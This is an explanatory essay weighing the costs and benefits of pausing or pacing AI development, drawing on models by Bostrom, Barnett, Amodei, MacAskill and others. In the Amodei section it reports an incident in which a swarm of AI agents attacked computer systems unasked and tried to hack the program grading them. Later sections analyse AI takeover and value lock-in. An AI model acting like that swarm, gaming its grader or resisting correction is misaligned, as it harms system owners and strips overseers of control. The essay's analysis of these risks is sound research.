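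The shift to safety also depends on decision-makers choosing it. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the 2020 model, Carl Shulman objects that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds a way that AI in particular could prevent the shift. If developers fix an AI's values before anyone notices that growth is increasing the danger, a powerful AI may keep underestimating that danger and never pay for safety measures.

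The argument's useful point about a short pause is that waiting is dangerous. A five-year halt at a risk of 0.1% a year adds about half a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. That is a serious increase, and Binder's model already includes it.

### Learning from use and learning from study

Barnett argues against waiting by pointing to aircraft, elevators and anesthesia, which he says became safe because millions of people used them, so engineers and doctors saw what went wrong and fixed it. He says long periods of thought or narrow laboratory experiments seldom achieved as much. He thinks AI is following the same path. In January 2026 he wrote that language models had become better at doing what users want and at keeping to their safety guidelines, and that he saw no evidence that this good behavior was an elaborate deception.

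The history is accurate, but it covers failures that left people alive to learn from them. When a patient died under anesthesia, the next surgeon could learn from the death, whereas a failed launch of superintelligence might leave nobody to build an improved version. Barnett's mechanism also doesn't require constant new models. If companies stopped training more capable systems for two years but kept selling their existing ones, the public would get two more years of experience with each. So his argument counts strongly against locking existing AI away, but much less against releasing new models more slowly.

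In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, shares part of Barnett's premise but comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. He agrees that a pause would have made little sense in 2023. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or meaningfully deceive anyone, so he compares studying them for signs of dangerous behavior to studying human psychology in bacteria. By September 2026, he thought the models had become "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He wrote that researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability.

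Two developments had changed Amodei's mind about the pace of AI development. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over much of the internet.

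The incident counts against Barnett's optimism about current models, but it fits his account of how technology improves. Agents misbehaved, the damage was small, and the industry learned something. His account fails only if some later failure is too big to learn from. Amodei thinks such a failure could come soon, and an industry that waits for a clear warning may suffer one before the warning comes.

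Bostrom's view in 2026 lies between theirs. He expects a "safety windfall" once developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but not yet released it at full scale. Until then, researchers work on weaker systems and must guess which lessons will carry over. Once the system exists, they can test it directly, raise its abilities slowly, and use it to work on its own safety. Bostrom imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress on safety, then about a year of fast progress, then a long slowdown as the easy problems run out.

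If he is right, a year of waiting just before release improves safety as much as several years of waiting now. He advises keeping that pause short because he focuses on people alive today, many of whom would die during a long one. A total utilitarian would keep waiting after the rapid early safety gains had slowed, until the gain from further waiting no longer outweighed the background risk.

#### How fast is safety improving?

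The 10% a year in the worked example stands for the chance that a system nobody has built will end in catastrophe, which is very hard to measure. The available evidence from 2026 is about the speed of particular kinds of safety work. The Noahpinion blog article *should we pace ai self improvement* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% in five to seven days, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time.

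If AI can do safety research that much faster, the launch risk might fall much faster than it did when people did all the work. But this evidence comes from only one problem and two researchers, and results that a program can score may be the easiest part of safety research. AI also speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). If safety and capability research both go twice as fast, humanity gets twice as much safety work done each year but has only half as many years to do it.

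Anthropic has also tried a short delay. It postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved staff to security and monitoring. Amodei said this helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is good evidence that a company can make use of extra time. It doesn't show how much safer the delay made anyone, because an "issue" could be anything from a trivial setting to a way to steal the model, and securing computers doesn't by itself give an AI good aims.

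So a yearly fall in launch risk of 1%, 10% or 50% is a guess. For a total utilitarian, this uncertainty affects how many decades to wait more than whether to wait a year. The evidence doesn't suggest a yearly fall as low as 0.4%.

### How pauses fail

A pause, or a campaign for one, could also make things worse. Bostrom's 2026 paper lists more than a dozen ways this could happen, and many of them undermine the assumption that risk falls with time.

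A pause might move AI development somewhere else. If one country stops, companies elsewhere can continue, perhaps with less care. If the rules exempt national security, AI research might shift from civilian laboratories to military ones, which are more secretive and more interested in weapons. Under an international agreement, some governments might cheat, and others might go to war because they suspect cheating.

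A pause can also come too early. If people see no benefit from it, they may refuse to pause later, when it would help. And if chips and algorithms kept improving while AI training was stopped, developers could jump to much more powerful systems when the pause ended, without first gaining practice on weaker ones. Suppose a five-year pause would normally cut the launch risk from 20% to 12%, but such a jump would raise it to 50%. The pause would still be worthwhile as long as the chance of a jump was below about one in five.

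Bostrom also worries that calls for a pause could backfire politically. They might produce rules that create work for inspectors without addressing the real dangers. They might provoke AI companies into playing down the risks and sidelining their safety researchers, or turn AI into a partisan issue on which nobody can compromise. If there is no pause and no disaster follows, the public may stop listening to the people who called for a pause.

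For a total utilitarian, the worst outcome is a pause that never ends. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrived, people might decide to wait a little longer. This could happen even if everyone was rational, because the people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer another few decades of safety work. In the worked example, a five-year pause raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 88%, but that advantage disappears if the pause has more than about a 9% chance of becoming permanent.

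Different kinds of pause face different dangers, as Bostrom points out:

| Who pauses | What would end the pause | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer, by using up its lead | A competitor catches up | Leads last only a few months |
| One government, by law | A political decision | Bureaucracy, military exemptions, and a risk of lasting too long |
| Most countries, by treaty | Agreement among governments | Secret programs, or enforcement so strict that it becomes permanent or tyrannical |

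He finds the first kind relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and can't last forever. It is also the shortest. A tightly enforced treaty could last for decades, but if it turned out to be a mistake, there would be no country where development could continue.

Bostrom doesn't say how probable these failures are, and a long list of possible failures doesn't show that failure is likely. Some of them exclude each other, since a call for a pause can't be both ignored and enforced by a world police. He also mentions that campaigns for a pause might help even when they fail, for example by winning more money for safety research. The list is most useful as a set of questions to ask about a particular proposal.

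### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the letter on the day it appeared, and the number of signatures later reached 1,171. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They aren't asking anyone to slow down yet, but they want the option because competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone.

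An option of this kind avoids some of the dangers Bostrom describes. Developing ways to verify that a rival has stopped training does not delay AI development, and a government that could verify this would be less likely to call a pause that only honest companies observed. The tools would still give somebody the power to stop AI development, which Verdon fears.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that would make developers wait before they use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the proposed wait as perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency free to lengthen it substantially. Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

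On Bostrom's timescale, a 90-day delay loses about a quarter of a billionth of the future's value. The wait is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by at least that proportion, for example from 80% to 80.00000002%. A background risk of 0.1% a year raises the required proportional gain to about 0.025%. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a 90-day wait lowers it to about 19.5%. This is a proportional gain in survival of about 0.6%, roughly 26 times the gain needed to offset the background risk.

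Those figures assume that the wait delays superintelligence by its full length, but the delay may be shorter because developers could keep improving AI with their older models. A shorter delay would do less harm and probably bring less benefit. The wait could still help by changing what the newest model works on. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the rule, which keeps each new frontier model out of capability research for that period. The wording allows the company to use the model for safety research during those two weeks, so safety research would get a short head start each time.

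Moving resources from capabilities to safety delays AI less than it might seem to. A formula in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic paper on pacing AI, implies that if total resources double every year, permanently halving the share spent on capabilities delays each milestone by less than a year, because growth in computing power and money soon makes up for the cut. The freed resources could still support a great deal of safety work in the meantime.

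Olle Häggström thinks Amodei's waits are absurdly short. He supposes that after six more generations of models, nobody could stop AI. Anthropic's 14-day waits would then add up to 84 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. In the worked example, waiting 84 days lowers the launch risk from 20% to 19.5%, and waiting 18 months lowers it to about 17%. A total utilitarian who accepts anything like these figures should agree with Häggström that both waits are far too short, because the best wait would last decades. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop even if its competitors don't. Whether that would help depends on who would take Anthropic's place, and Amodei says it would be a less careful company or an authoritarian government.

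*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei's rivals at OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have instead proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI may become, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. The length of the wait would then depend on evidence of safety, not a fixed schedule. It would be longer when safety work went badly, which is when waiting is most useful, but it could last forever if no proof satisfied the regulator.

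David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses now use. In September, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also rejected an approval process for new models and preferred to rely on product liability to keep companies in check. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

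The worry about small firms is a reasonable objection to audits, but it applies less to the waiting period, which would cover only frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. Liability works well for ordinary harms but badly for the largest ones, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue. Asking companies to slow down voluntarily also doesn't address the competition that the employees' letter describes.

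Regulatory capture would matter to a total utilitarian mainly if it left a few companies in control of the most powerful AI, making a permanent tyranny more likely. Amodei's waiting period needs to improve humanity's odds by only two parts in ten billion to offset the starlight lost, but a very small increase in the risk of tyranny would cancel that gain. Supporters of the wait therefore need evidence that it would reduce the danger overall, which the size of the universe can't provide.

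## Whether an AI takeover would forfeit the future

The calculations so far assume that a failed launch of superintelligence leaves a future worth almost nothing. Barnett's point about replacement challenges that assumption. In steps, his argument is:

1. An asteroid that left Earth lifeless would leave nobody here to settle space.
2. AIs that destroyed humanity would probably carry on and could settle it themselves.
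3. An AI takeover therefore threatens the people now alive, but not the astronomical future.
4. So we should compare AI's risks and benefits on the scale of present lives.

If he is right, reducing the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point doesn't justify a delay of ten million years, though the same reduction in the risk from asteroids still does.

### Who would settle space instead

The contrast with the asteroid is weaker if other kinds of extinction might not leave space empty either, as William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilization before Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos at around 50%. If both chances were one half, space would stay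 empty only a quarter of the time. If the replacements also lived as well as we would have, preventing human extinction would be worth about 75% less than if space would otherwise stay empty. The possibility of replacement therefore weakens the case for preventing pandemics as well as the case for preventing AI takeover.

The possibility of aliens also makes a takeover look worse, because spreading AIs could occupy space that aliens would have used well. In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Philip Trammell assume that civilizations which meet split the contested resources evenly. If aliens would settle half of the space within our reach in our absence, and would live as well as we would, an asteroid that wiped out humanity would lose half the value of that space. A takeover by AIs that feel nothing and make nothing worthwhile would be worse, losing three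 quarters of the value, because the AIs would also take half of the aliens' share.

Barnett's claim that the AIs would carry on is plausible, and MacAskill also thinks they probably would. They would not if, for example, someone used AI to design a virus that killed everyone before machines could run power stations and chip factories by themselves.

The argument's weakest step is inferring that the future's astronomical value is safe as long as someone settles space. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers a civilization that wastes its potential, and his 2002 list of such risks includes a superintelligence that takes over and pursues the faulty goals its makers gave it.

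A 2015 technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute defines an existential catastrophe as an event that loses a large fraction of expected value, because a civilization can lose part of its potential without losing all of it. Under this definition, whether an AI takeover would forfeit the future depends on how much value the AI civilization would create.

### How good the AI civilization has to be

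Let f be the value of an AI civilization's future as a fraction of the value of a human-guided one. If f is 0.5, the AIs' future is half as good as ours would have been. Averting a takeover then saves only the difference:

Value of averting a takeover = (1 − f) × value of the human-guided future

On Bostrom's timescale, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point justifies at least this much delay:

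Years of delay = 10 million × (1 − f)

| Value of the AI future (f) | Delay justified by one percentage point |
|---|---|
| −1 (as bad as ours would be good) | 20 million years |
| 0 | 10 million years |
| 0.5 | 5 million years |
| 0.99 | 100,000 years |
| 0.999999 | 10 years |
| 1 | None |

Barnett would refuse a ten-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If the only loss from waiting were starlight, a total utilitarian could agree with him only if the AI future were worth at least 99.9999% of ours. Even a 10% chance that the AIs die out before leaving Earth would lower that fraction, f, to 0.9, unless the AIs that did spread did better than we would.

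Background risk makes Barnett's task much easier. In the earlier example, the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, while pandemics, wars and other dangers add a risk of 0.1% a year. The best wait was 29 years when a failed launch left nothing of value. If every failed launch is instead a takeover, and the other dangers still leave nothing, the best wait falls to about 22 years when f is 0.5 and about 7 years when f is 0.9. Above roughly 0.95, a total utilitarian should launch immediately, because another year of waiting risks losing the entire future to the other dangers, only to reduce the risk of a takeover that would lose a twentieth of its value.

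So in this example, Barnett can defeat a realistic case for delay if the AIs are very good, even if they aren't near-perfect. But if another species or aliens would make up for three quarters of what a pandemic destroyed, the threshold rises to about 0.99.

### What the successors might be like

Barnett makes his fullest case for AI successors in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. An "unaligned" AI doesn't share human preferences, but he points out that total utilitarianism gives those preferences no special weight, so conscious AIs with satisfied desires would count as much as people with satisfied desires. He thinks such AIs probably would be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness has apparently evolved more than once. Most theories of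 consciousness also explain it by how a mind processes information, and a computer could process information in the same way.

Strange goals wouldn't necessarily make the AIs' lives worthless. Barnett compares an AI that wants a paperclip to a person who wants a luxury wristwatch. Neither object matters much in itself, but getting it might satisfy whoever wants it.

He also has a low opinion of a future controlled by humans. Few people are total utilitarians, and he expects humans who controlled advanced AI to spend most of its output on themselves and their families. People breed animals for food, and they protect wild land that could hold datacenters full of conscious AIs. He thinks that in either future, machines would be conscious mainly if conscious machines happened to be cheaper to run. He concludes that aligning AI with human preferences could be good or bad by total utilitarian standards,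 and is plausibly about neutral.

#### Nobody home

Bostrom fears a civilization of unconscious machines, which he calls "a Disneyland without children". If only experience matters, f would be zero for such a civilization. Barnett replies that this worry depends on giving biological brains a special status that nobody has justified.

Even philosophers who take digital minds seriously are far from certain that such minds would matter morally as much as humans do. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) considers Emma, an imagined emulation of a whole human brain on a computer. It suggests that a reasonable person would give at least a 50% probability to Emma being conscious and having moral interests, and it says that any reasonable person would give at least a 1% probability to her interests being comparable to an ordinary human's. Those probabilities are strong reasons to treat Emma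 well, but they are far below the confidence that an f of 0.99 would require. Emma is also an easy case, because she copies the workings of a brain, and an AI that took over probably wouldn't.

Barnett answers this well by pointing out that the same doubt applies to the human-guided future. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital whoever is in charge. If digital minds can't feel anything, both futures could contain almost no conscious beings. Doubts about consciousness lower f only if humans would do better than runaway AIs at working out which machines can feel and building those. Anyone thinking of uploading their own mind has a motive to find out whether the copy would experience anything, but companies that own AI workers have a motive not to investigate whether those workers can feel.

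#### Conscious, but wasting the galaxies

The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks comparing AIs to corporations is just as realistic as the optimists' picture of them as our children, spreading through space and making their own odd kind of art. He imagines an "automated PepsiCo" that spreads through space maximizing something like profit.

Christiano distinguishes whether a creature's welfare matters from whether the things it wants are worth having, and he thinks the second matters more for the long-run future. For example, a civilization of conscious paperclip makers might put a thousandth of its resources into minds that enjoyed the work and the rest into paperclips. It would then hold a thousandth as much happiness as a civilization that put everything into equally happy minds, so f could be tiny even if all its members were content.

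Barnett doubts that real AIs would want anything as pointless as paperclips. Developers train them largely on human writing, so he expects them to pick up human ideas about what has value. He concedes that an AI could understand those ideas without caring about them. The training does make literal paperclips less likely, but Barnett's argument requires much more than that, because an AI could share most of our concepts and still use the galaxies in ways that we, or an impartial judge, would consider poor.

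People can have this worry without being prejudiced against machines. Soares, who wants a global ban on advanced AI, believes machines can be people and hopes our descendants will have values that astonish us. But he doesn't expect a good future without a large effort by humanity.

#### Worse than nothing

An AI civilization could also have negative value. In 2002, Bostrom imagined an uploaded human mind improving itself until it ruled the world, and wrote that a world built around its selfish preferences could be "worse than worthless". MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) describes possible outcomes of a takeover ranging from a flourishing machine civilization to an AI that simulates its enemies to torture them.

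Even a small chance of such a future lowers the average. Suppose the AI future has a 99% chance of being exactly as good as ours and a 1% chance of being as bad as ours would be good. The expected f is then 0.98, which on Bostrom's timescale justifies 200,000 years of delay for each percentage point reduction in takeover risk.

Some AI futures could also be better than ours, which would raise the average. Barnett accepts that a utilitarian might prefer AIs to replace us if they turned resources into wellbeing more efficiently than humans do. He thinks nobody can tell which future would be better. But this uncertainty makes f equal to 1 only if the better and worse possibilities balance almost exactly. A long delay is worthwhile if AI futures are even slightly worse than ours on average, and a takeover would be welcome if they are slightly better.

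Many people would reject that second conclusion because they care about the survival of humanity itself. Barnett calls their view "human species preservationism" and rejects it as a bias in favor of one species. But the case for caution doesn't depend on that view. Someone with no attachment to *Homo sapiens* who thought AIs would do 99% as well as us would still have reason to accept a 100,000-year delay to reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point.

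### Whether an AI's values would last

Barnett's second argument applies even if f is low. He says that anyone who wants to delay AI for the sake of the far future must show that delay would permanently change which civilization ends up in control. If AIs with much the same values would take over eventually, delay only gives humans a few more years in charge. The effects of delay on values might "wash out", as most effects of ancient politics presumably have.

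Barnett also objects that his critics count the long-run effects of AI safety research but only the near-term effects of faster AI development. Safety research might make AIs kinder to people in the near future, and it might also shape what AIs value millions of years later. Faster development would bring people better medicine sooner, and it might also make very large populations more likely in the long run, which a total utilitarian would welcome. He considers both long-run effects speculative.

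MacAskill agrees with part of this. If nobody can predictably influence how good a future civilization will be, then preventing an AI takeover wouldn't predictably improve the long-run future. He uses the point against people who worry about AI takeover but dismiss other influences on civilization's values, such as whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world, because the same skepticism should apply to both.

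But MacAskill doubts that the influence of particular values will keep fading over time. He thinks civilization may settle into a lasting state, much as a roulette ball bounces unpredictably and then settles into one slot. In the past, rulers died and their heirs wanted different things, or an unexpected invention gave power to someone else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, might remove these sources of change.

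He describes how a dominant government could make its constitution last:

- It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to want to enforce it.
- It puts that AGI in charge of the police and the army, which by then consist largely of machines.
- It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no local disaster can destroy them all.
- As the working AGIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

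The last step would be like bringing James Madison back to life whenever Americans disagreed about what he had meant. *AGI and lock in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the technical reason to expect this to work. Computers can detect and correct errors in stored data, so a set of values could last for millions or even billions of years with almost no chance of accidental change. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy every copy.

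An AI that took over could use the same methods without needing to persuade a parliament or prepare a successor. Settling space could make its position more secure, because if a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles it first could keep it indefinitely.

A regime could achieve this in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that can at first hold power for only ten years, but uses those years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

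These mechanisms show that permanent values are possible, but a rival might prevent them, or rulers might prefer to let their values develop. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson agrees with MacAskill about the size and importance of the future but disagrees with him about lock-in. MacAskill himself isn't confident about lock-in. He expects events this century to settle about a third of the present uncertainty, measured as variance, about how valuable the future will be.

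The reply to Barnett holds even if lock-in is unlikely. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that the values of whoever controls the first superintelligence will last, and that f would be 0.5 if they did. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point would still justify delaying the use of starlight by 50,000 years. Someone could refuse to act on such a small probability, but that is a different objection from saying that the effects won't last.

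Barnett's complaint about unequal comparisons also has an answer. Values can last because the agents who hold them work to preserve them, whereas nobody works to preserve a one-year head start. The galaxies that a head start would save are a lasting benefit, but Ord's estimate already includes them. As Barnett suggests, a movement for larger populations might also have a permanent influence, but building the same AI a year earlier wouldn't obviously strengthen it.

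### Survival doesn't secure most of the value

The human-guided future used for comparison so far might be a low standard. Forethought's 2025 essay series *Better Futures* argues that humanity could survive, keep control of its AI, and still miss most of what it could have achieved. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if we survive, at less than 1% of what it might be. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written with Fin Moorhouse, he puts it at 5% to 10%.

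The low estimate comes from the idea that the best futures are a narrow target and that people may never agree on what it is. Most people today want better health and less poverty, which are useful on almost any view of a good life. Once everyone has health and wealth, people will have to decide what to use them for. Someone who values pleasure might fill a galaxy with minds in unbroken bliss, while someone who values satisfied preferences might think those minds had hardly any life at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. People who set off from the same place in different directions are still close after ten meters but far apart after a hundred miles.

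Moorhouse and MacAskill take only limited comfort from past moral progress, because oppressed groups often won their rights by protesting and striking. Chickens can't do that, and a company could design digital workers that never complain. Advice from superintelligent AI would correct many factual mistakes, but people who start with different values might still reach different conclusions. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in bargaining, in which groups with different values each get much of what they want.

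MacAskill and Trammell express the stakes as a product:

Expected value of the future = chance of surviving × value of the future if we survive

Here "surviving" means avoiding any catastrophe that leaves the future close to worthless, and the second factor is the future's quality as a fraction of the best achievable. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and quality is 10%, for a product of 8%. Raising survival to 81% brings the product to 8.1%, while raising quality to 11% brings it to 8.8%, a gain eight times as large. Quality still might not be the better thing to work on, because a percentage point of it might be much harder to gain. MacAskill and Trammell say that if their case fails, this is probably why. But work on quality is neglected. *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* estimates that around ten people work specifically on the chance of a near-best future.

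They also suspect that a world that barely avoids disaster is likely to be badly run in other ways. In their example, half of possible worlds are well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% as much as the best one. The other half are badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. Anyone who prevents a catastrophe is 95% likely to be in a badly run world, so the future they save is worth 1.9% on average, compared with 10% across all worlds.

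A future could score low without being miserable. As a commenter notes in a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, even our world without any of its harm or pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

These estimates support Barnett's argument in one respect. If humans would achieve only 8% of the value of the best future, AIs would also need to achieve only 8% for f to be 1. But if AIs achieved 1%, f would be only about 0.12. And the narrower the range of very good futures, the less reason there is to expect AIs with different values to get as close to the best one as humans would.

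### Haste, delay and the quality of the future

If waiting a year raised the quality of the future from 10% to 10.01% of the best possible, the proportional gain would be one part in a thousand. That is a million times the loss from a year's delay on Bostrom's timescale, and just enough to offset a background risk of 0.1%.

MacAskill does want to slow the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI rapidly improves AI, because this would postpone many hard-to-reverse decisions at once. People would have longer to work out what rights digital minds should have, for example. He also suggests postponing large-scale space settlement, because the first groups to arrive might permanently keep what they took. Bostrom counted such delay as waste, but at Ord's rate a fifty-year wait would lose only one in a hundred million of the reachable galaxies. The wait would easily be worth it if it produced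 a better way of sharing out the rest.

Slowing down could also make the future worse. A nuclear war or pandemic during the delay might kill billions without ending civilization, and MacAskill expects the survivors to be less trusting and cooperative. He also thinks the world is more democratic today than we should expect if history were rerun. If so, waiting risks losing unusually good conditions. He suggests speeding up AI development in democracies so that autocracies don't dominate, and he would like the leading country to use its lead to slow down at the critical time. But a country that is far ahead could become an autocracy itself, so he wants several companies or allied governments to share power.

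Developers could also raise f directly, by giving AIs decent values in case control fails. If the chance of takeover is 20% and f is 0.5, raising f to 0.6 would add as much expected value as cutting the chance of takeover to 16%. An AI that cared somewhat about people might leave them a flourishing Earth and take only the distant stars. MacAskill doubts that companies will put much effort into giving AIs such values, because they want models that behave predictably and avoid controversial moral judgments. Doing so also conflicts with safety, since an AI with strong moral convictions of its own may be less willing to let humans correct it.

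## If only people alive today count

A person-affecting utilitarian cares about unused starlight only if someone alive today will live to use it. Bostrom considers two possibilities under this view in section IV of his 2003 paper.

In one scenario, nobody alive today lives long enough to benefit from settling space. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people alive in 2003. Bostrom calls that a large disaster but places it "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would be one important cause among several, and people would have to work out where they personally could do the most good.

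The other possibility is that new technology halts aging in time for some people alive today to see the galaxies settled. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1%, given how often technological forecasts fail. The value of that chance depends on how much one person could benefit from so many resources. Bill Gates doesn't seem vastly happier than people with far less money, which suggests that extra resources soon add little. But future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, whose benefits might not diminish in the same way. If so, even a 1% chance of living for billions of subjective years would be extremely valuable.

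A person can lose that prize by dying in a catastrophe or of old age before it arrives. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to balance safety against speed, but the 2003 paper doesn't quantify the tradeoff. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which Bostrom published in 2026, provides numbers for it.

### A risky operation

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient, but without it the patient will probably die within months, and a successful operation would bring many healthy years. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which people who want to stop AI development sometimes use, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, but nobody is safe now, since about 170,000 people die every day.

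His first model allows only two choices, which are to launch superintelligence immediately or never to launch it. Without it, he assumes, people alive today will live another 40 years on average. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

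(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%

The 97% figure depends heavily on how much medicine would extend life. If superintelligence raised the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would rise to 67%.

The model also leaves out the option most people would want, which is to wait until the operation is safer. A patient who expects a better surgeon next year could postpone surgery instead of having it today or never.

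### When to operate

Bostrom's next model adds that option. It has four inputs:

- p₀ is the risk that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces that risk.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before a successful launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate afterwards, which he sets at 1/1,400.

Life expectancy is highest when the wait is:

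Best wait in years = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, it is best to launch at once. For a launch risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, r is about 0.105. The expression in square brackets is then 0.2 × 0.130 ÷ 0.0243, or about 1.07. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by 0.105 gives a delay of 0.67 years, or about eight months.

By then the launch risk has fallen only to 18.6%. Another year of safety work would lower it by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would miss a successful launch because they died during that year. For a total utilitarian with the same 20% risk and the same rate of safety progress, the best wait was 29 years with a background risk of 0.1% a year, and 160 years with no background risk. The total utilitarian waits longer because a year's delay loses only a billionth of the future on Bostrom's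 timescale, whereas 2.5% of the people alive today would die in that year.

Slow safety progress lengthens the total utilitarian's wait, because later generations can collect the gains, but people alive today can't wait that long. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait for them in Bostrom's model is 3.9 years if the risk halves every year and 9.4 years if it falls by 10% a year. If it falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once.

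Much of the urgency comes from the prospect of a very long life. If a successful launch raised the average remaining life only to 60 years, the best wait in the 20% example would be about 11 years instead of eight months. Raising the average from 1,400 years to infinity would shorten the wait by only about three months.

#### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. The table shows how long it is best to wait before launching if the launch risk falls each year by 10% of its current level.

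| Version of the model | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less, at 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch is also twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years |
| People are also averse to risk | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because the extra centuries are far away, while the years a failed launch would destroy are close. A better life after the launch shortens the wait, since each year of waiting is then spent living a worse life. If life improved enough, discounting would shorten the wait too, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

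The prospect of a better life can justify only so much haste. With a 3% discount rate and safety progress of 10% a year, waiting is best whenever the launch risk is above 34%, however good life would be afterwards. This is because a better life also gives people more reason to improve their chance of reaching it.

Risk aversion matters because few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom represents this by giving each additional year of life less value than the one before, using a mild rate of decline from health economics. In the launch-or-never model, this would lower the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%. Nobody has evidence about how people would value their thousandth year, so the decline could be much steeper, which would favor more caution.

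### Too many deaths, too soon

The 2.5% death rate doesn't match the death toll Bostrom quotes. If 2.5% of eight billion people died in a year, about 550,000 would die each day. The real figure is 170,000 a day, or about 0.8% of people a year. The calculation that follows is this report's own. The criticisms described later in this section concern other assumptions.

Bostrom gets 2.5% by dividing one by 40. A constant yearly death rate of 1 in 40 gives people 40 more years on average, but it overstates how many will die soon. It implies that 22% of the people alive today will die within ten years, whereas at the present rate about 8% will. Half the world's people are younger than about 30, and most of their deaths are decades away. As they age, the yearly death rate among today's people will climb from 0.8% to well above 2.5%.

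Whether to wait one more year depends on how many people would die in that year, so the formula should use the death rate at the time of the launch. In the 20% example, the best wait is nearly 11 years if that rate is 0.8%, and between eight and nine years if it has risen to 1% by then. The best wait is therefore roughly a decade instead of eight months, and by the end of it the launch risk would have fallen to between 6% and 8%.

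The correction also lowers the level of risk below which an immediate launch is best. With 10% yearly safety progress, that threshold is about 19% using Bostrom's death rate and about 6% using the actual rate.

The effect is smaller in some of the other versions. With 3% discounting and a life twice as good after the launch, the correction turns an immediate launch into a wait of about two years. The correction doesn't affect the 97% threshold, which depends on the total number of years people have left, not on when they die.

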